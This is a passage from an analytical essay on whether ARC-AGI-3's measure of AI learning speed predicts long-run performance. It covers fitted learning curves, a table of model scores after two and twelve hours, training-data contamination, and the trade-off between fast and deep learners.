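The two-hour gain also depends on both how high an agent can score and how soon it gets there. Suppose two agents follow the curve that the benchmark's developers fitted, with its steepness parameter equal to 1. One has a ceiling of 40 points and takes an hour to get halfway, while the other has a ceiling of 80 and takes four hours. Both have 26.7 points after two hours, so they have the same learning speed, but after 12 hours they have 36.9 and 60. Doubling an agent's ceiling also doubles its two-hour gain, even if the time it takes to get halfway stays the same. The eightfold rise could therefore reflect higher ceilings, earlier progress or both.

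The best available evidence on whether early results predict 12-hour results is still the full set of 134 tasks, where the models' ranking stayed the same from two hours to 12. Their gains after the first two hours followed that ranking less closely:

| Model | Score after 2 hours | Gain over the next 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 9.6 |
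| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 7.7 |

GLM-5.1 was fourth after two hours but then gained almost as much as GPT-5.5. Unlike the 18-task measure, these scores don't control for what the models knew at the start, so they are weaker evidence that learning speed itself predicts the final result.

### Knowledge that looks like speed

Agents with similar first scores may know different things. Two agents might both fail at first because of the same software error, but one recognises the error message and remembers the usual fix. It improves faster because of something it knew before the test. Chollet's formula would count that knowledge among the agent's priors, but the agent's first score doesn't reflect it.

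Chollet's remedy is to use tasks that are new to both the system and its developers, and that require only knowledge people have from birth. But it is hard to keep a popular test unfamiliar. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 on an earlier version of the benchmark, the model's reasoning correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour code. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the model's training included a lot of ARC data. The private games differ from the public ones partly to make such preparation less useful.

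Someone who only needs a working program may not care whether its speed comes from knowledge or from a better way of learning. The difference matters more in a search for a seed AI, which will have to solve problems its developers never prepared it for.

### When the fast learner is the right choice

The other main objection is that a speed score can't show how good a learner will become. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* accepts that skill-acquisition efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. ARC-AGI-3 can't settle this because every game ends when the agent completes the last level. Two agents that finish every game may differ greatly in what they could do on a problem with no final level.

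Defenders of speed can reply that a long life may consist of many short tasks. Suppose the environment changes every 100 steps and both learners must start again from zero. A will average 54 points and B 33, however many tasks they face, so A is the better choice even for a run of a million steps. B has the higher average only if each task lasts longer than about 257 steps. The tester therefore has to consider the length of each task as well as the length of the whole run.

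This reply assumes that B carries nothing over from one task to the next. If B's finer distinctions remain useful on later tasks, it might start each new task with an advantage and eventually overtake A on short tasks too. A test that resets both learners before every task can't show whether this happens.

It also assumes that A keeps learning at the same speed. But the networks that Dohare and colleagues studied lost plasticity, which means they became slower to learn new tasks. So even a tester who cares only about learning speed has to measure it again after the learner has been through many tasks.
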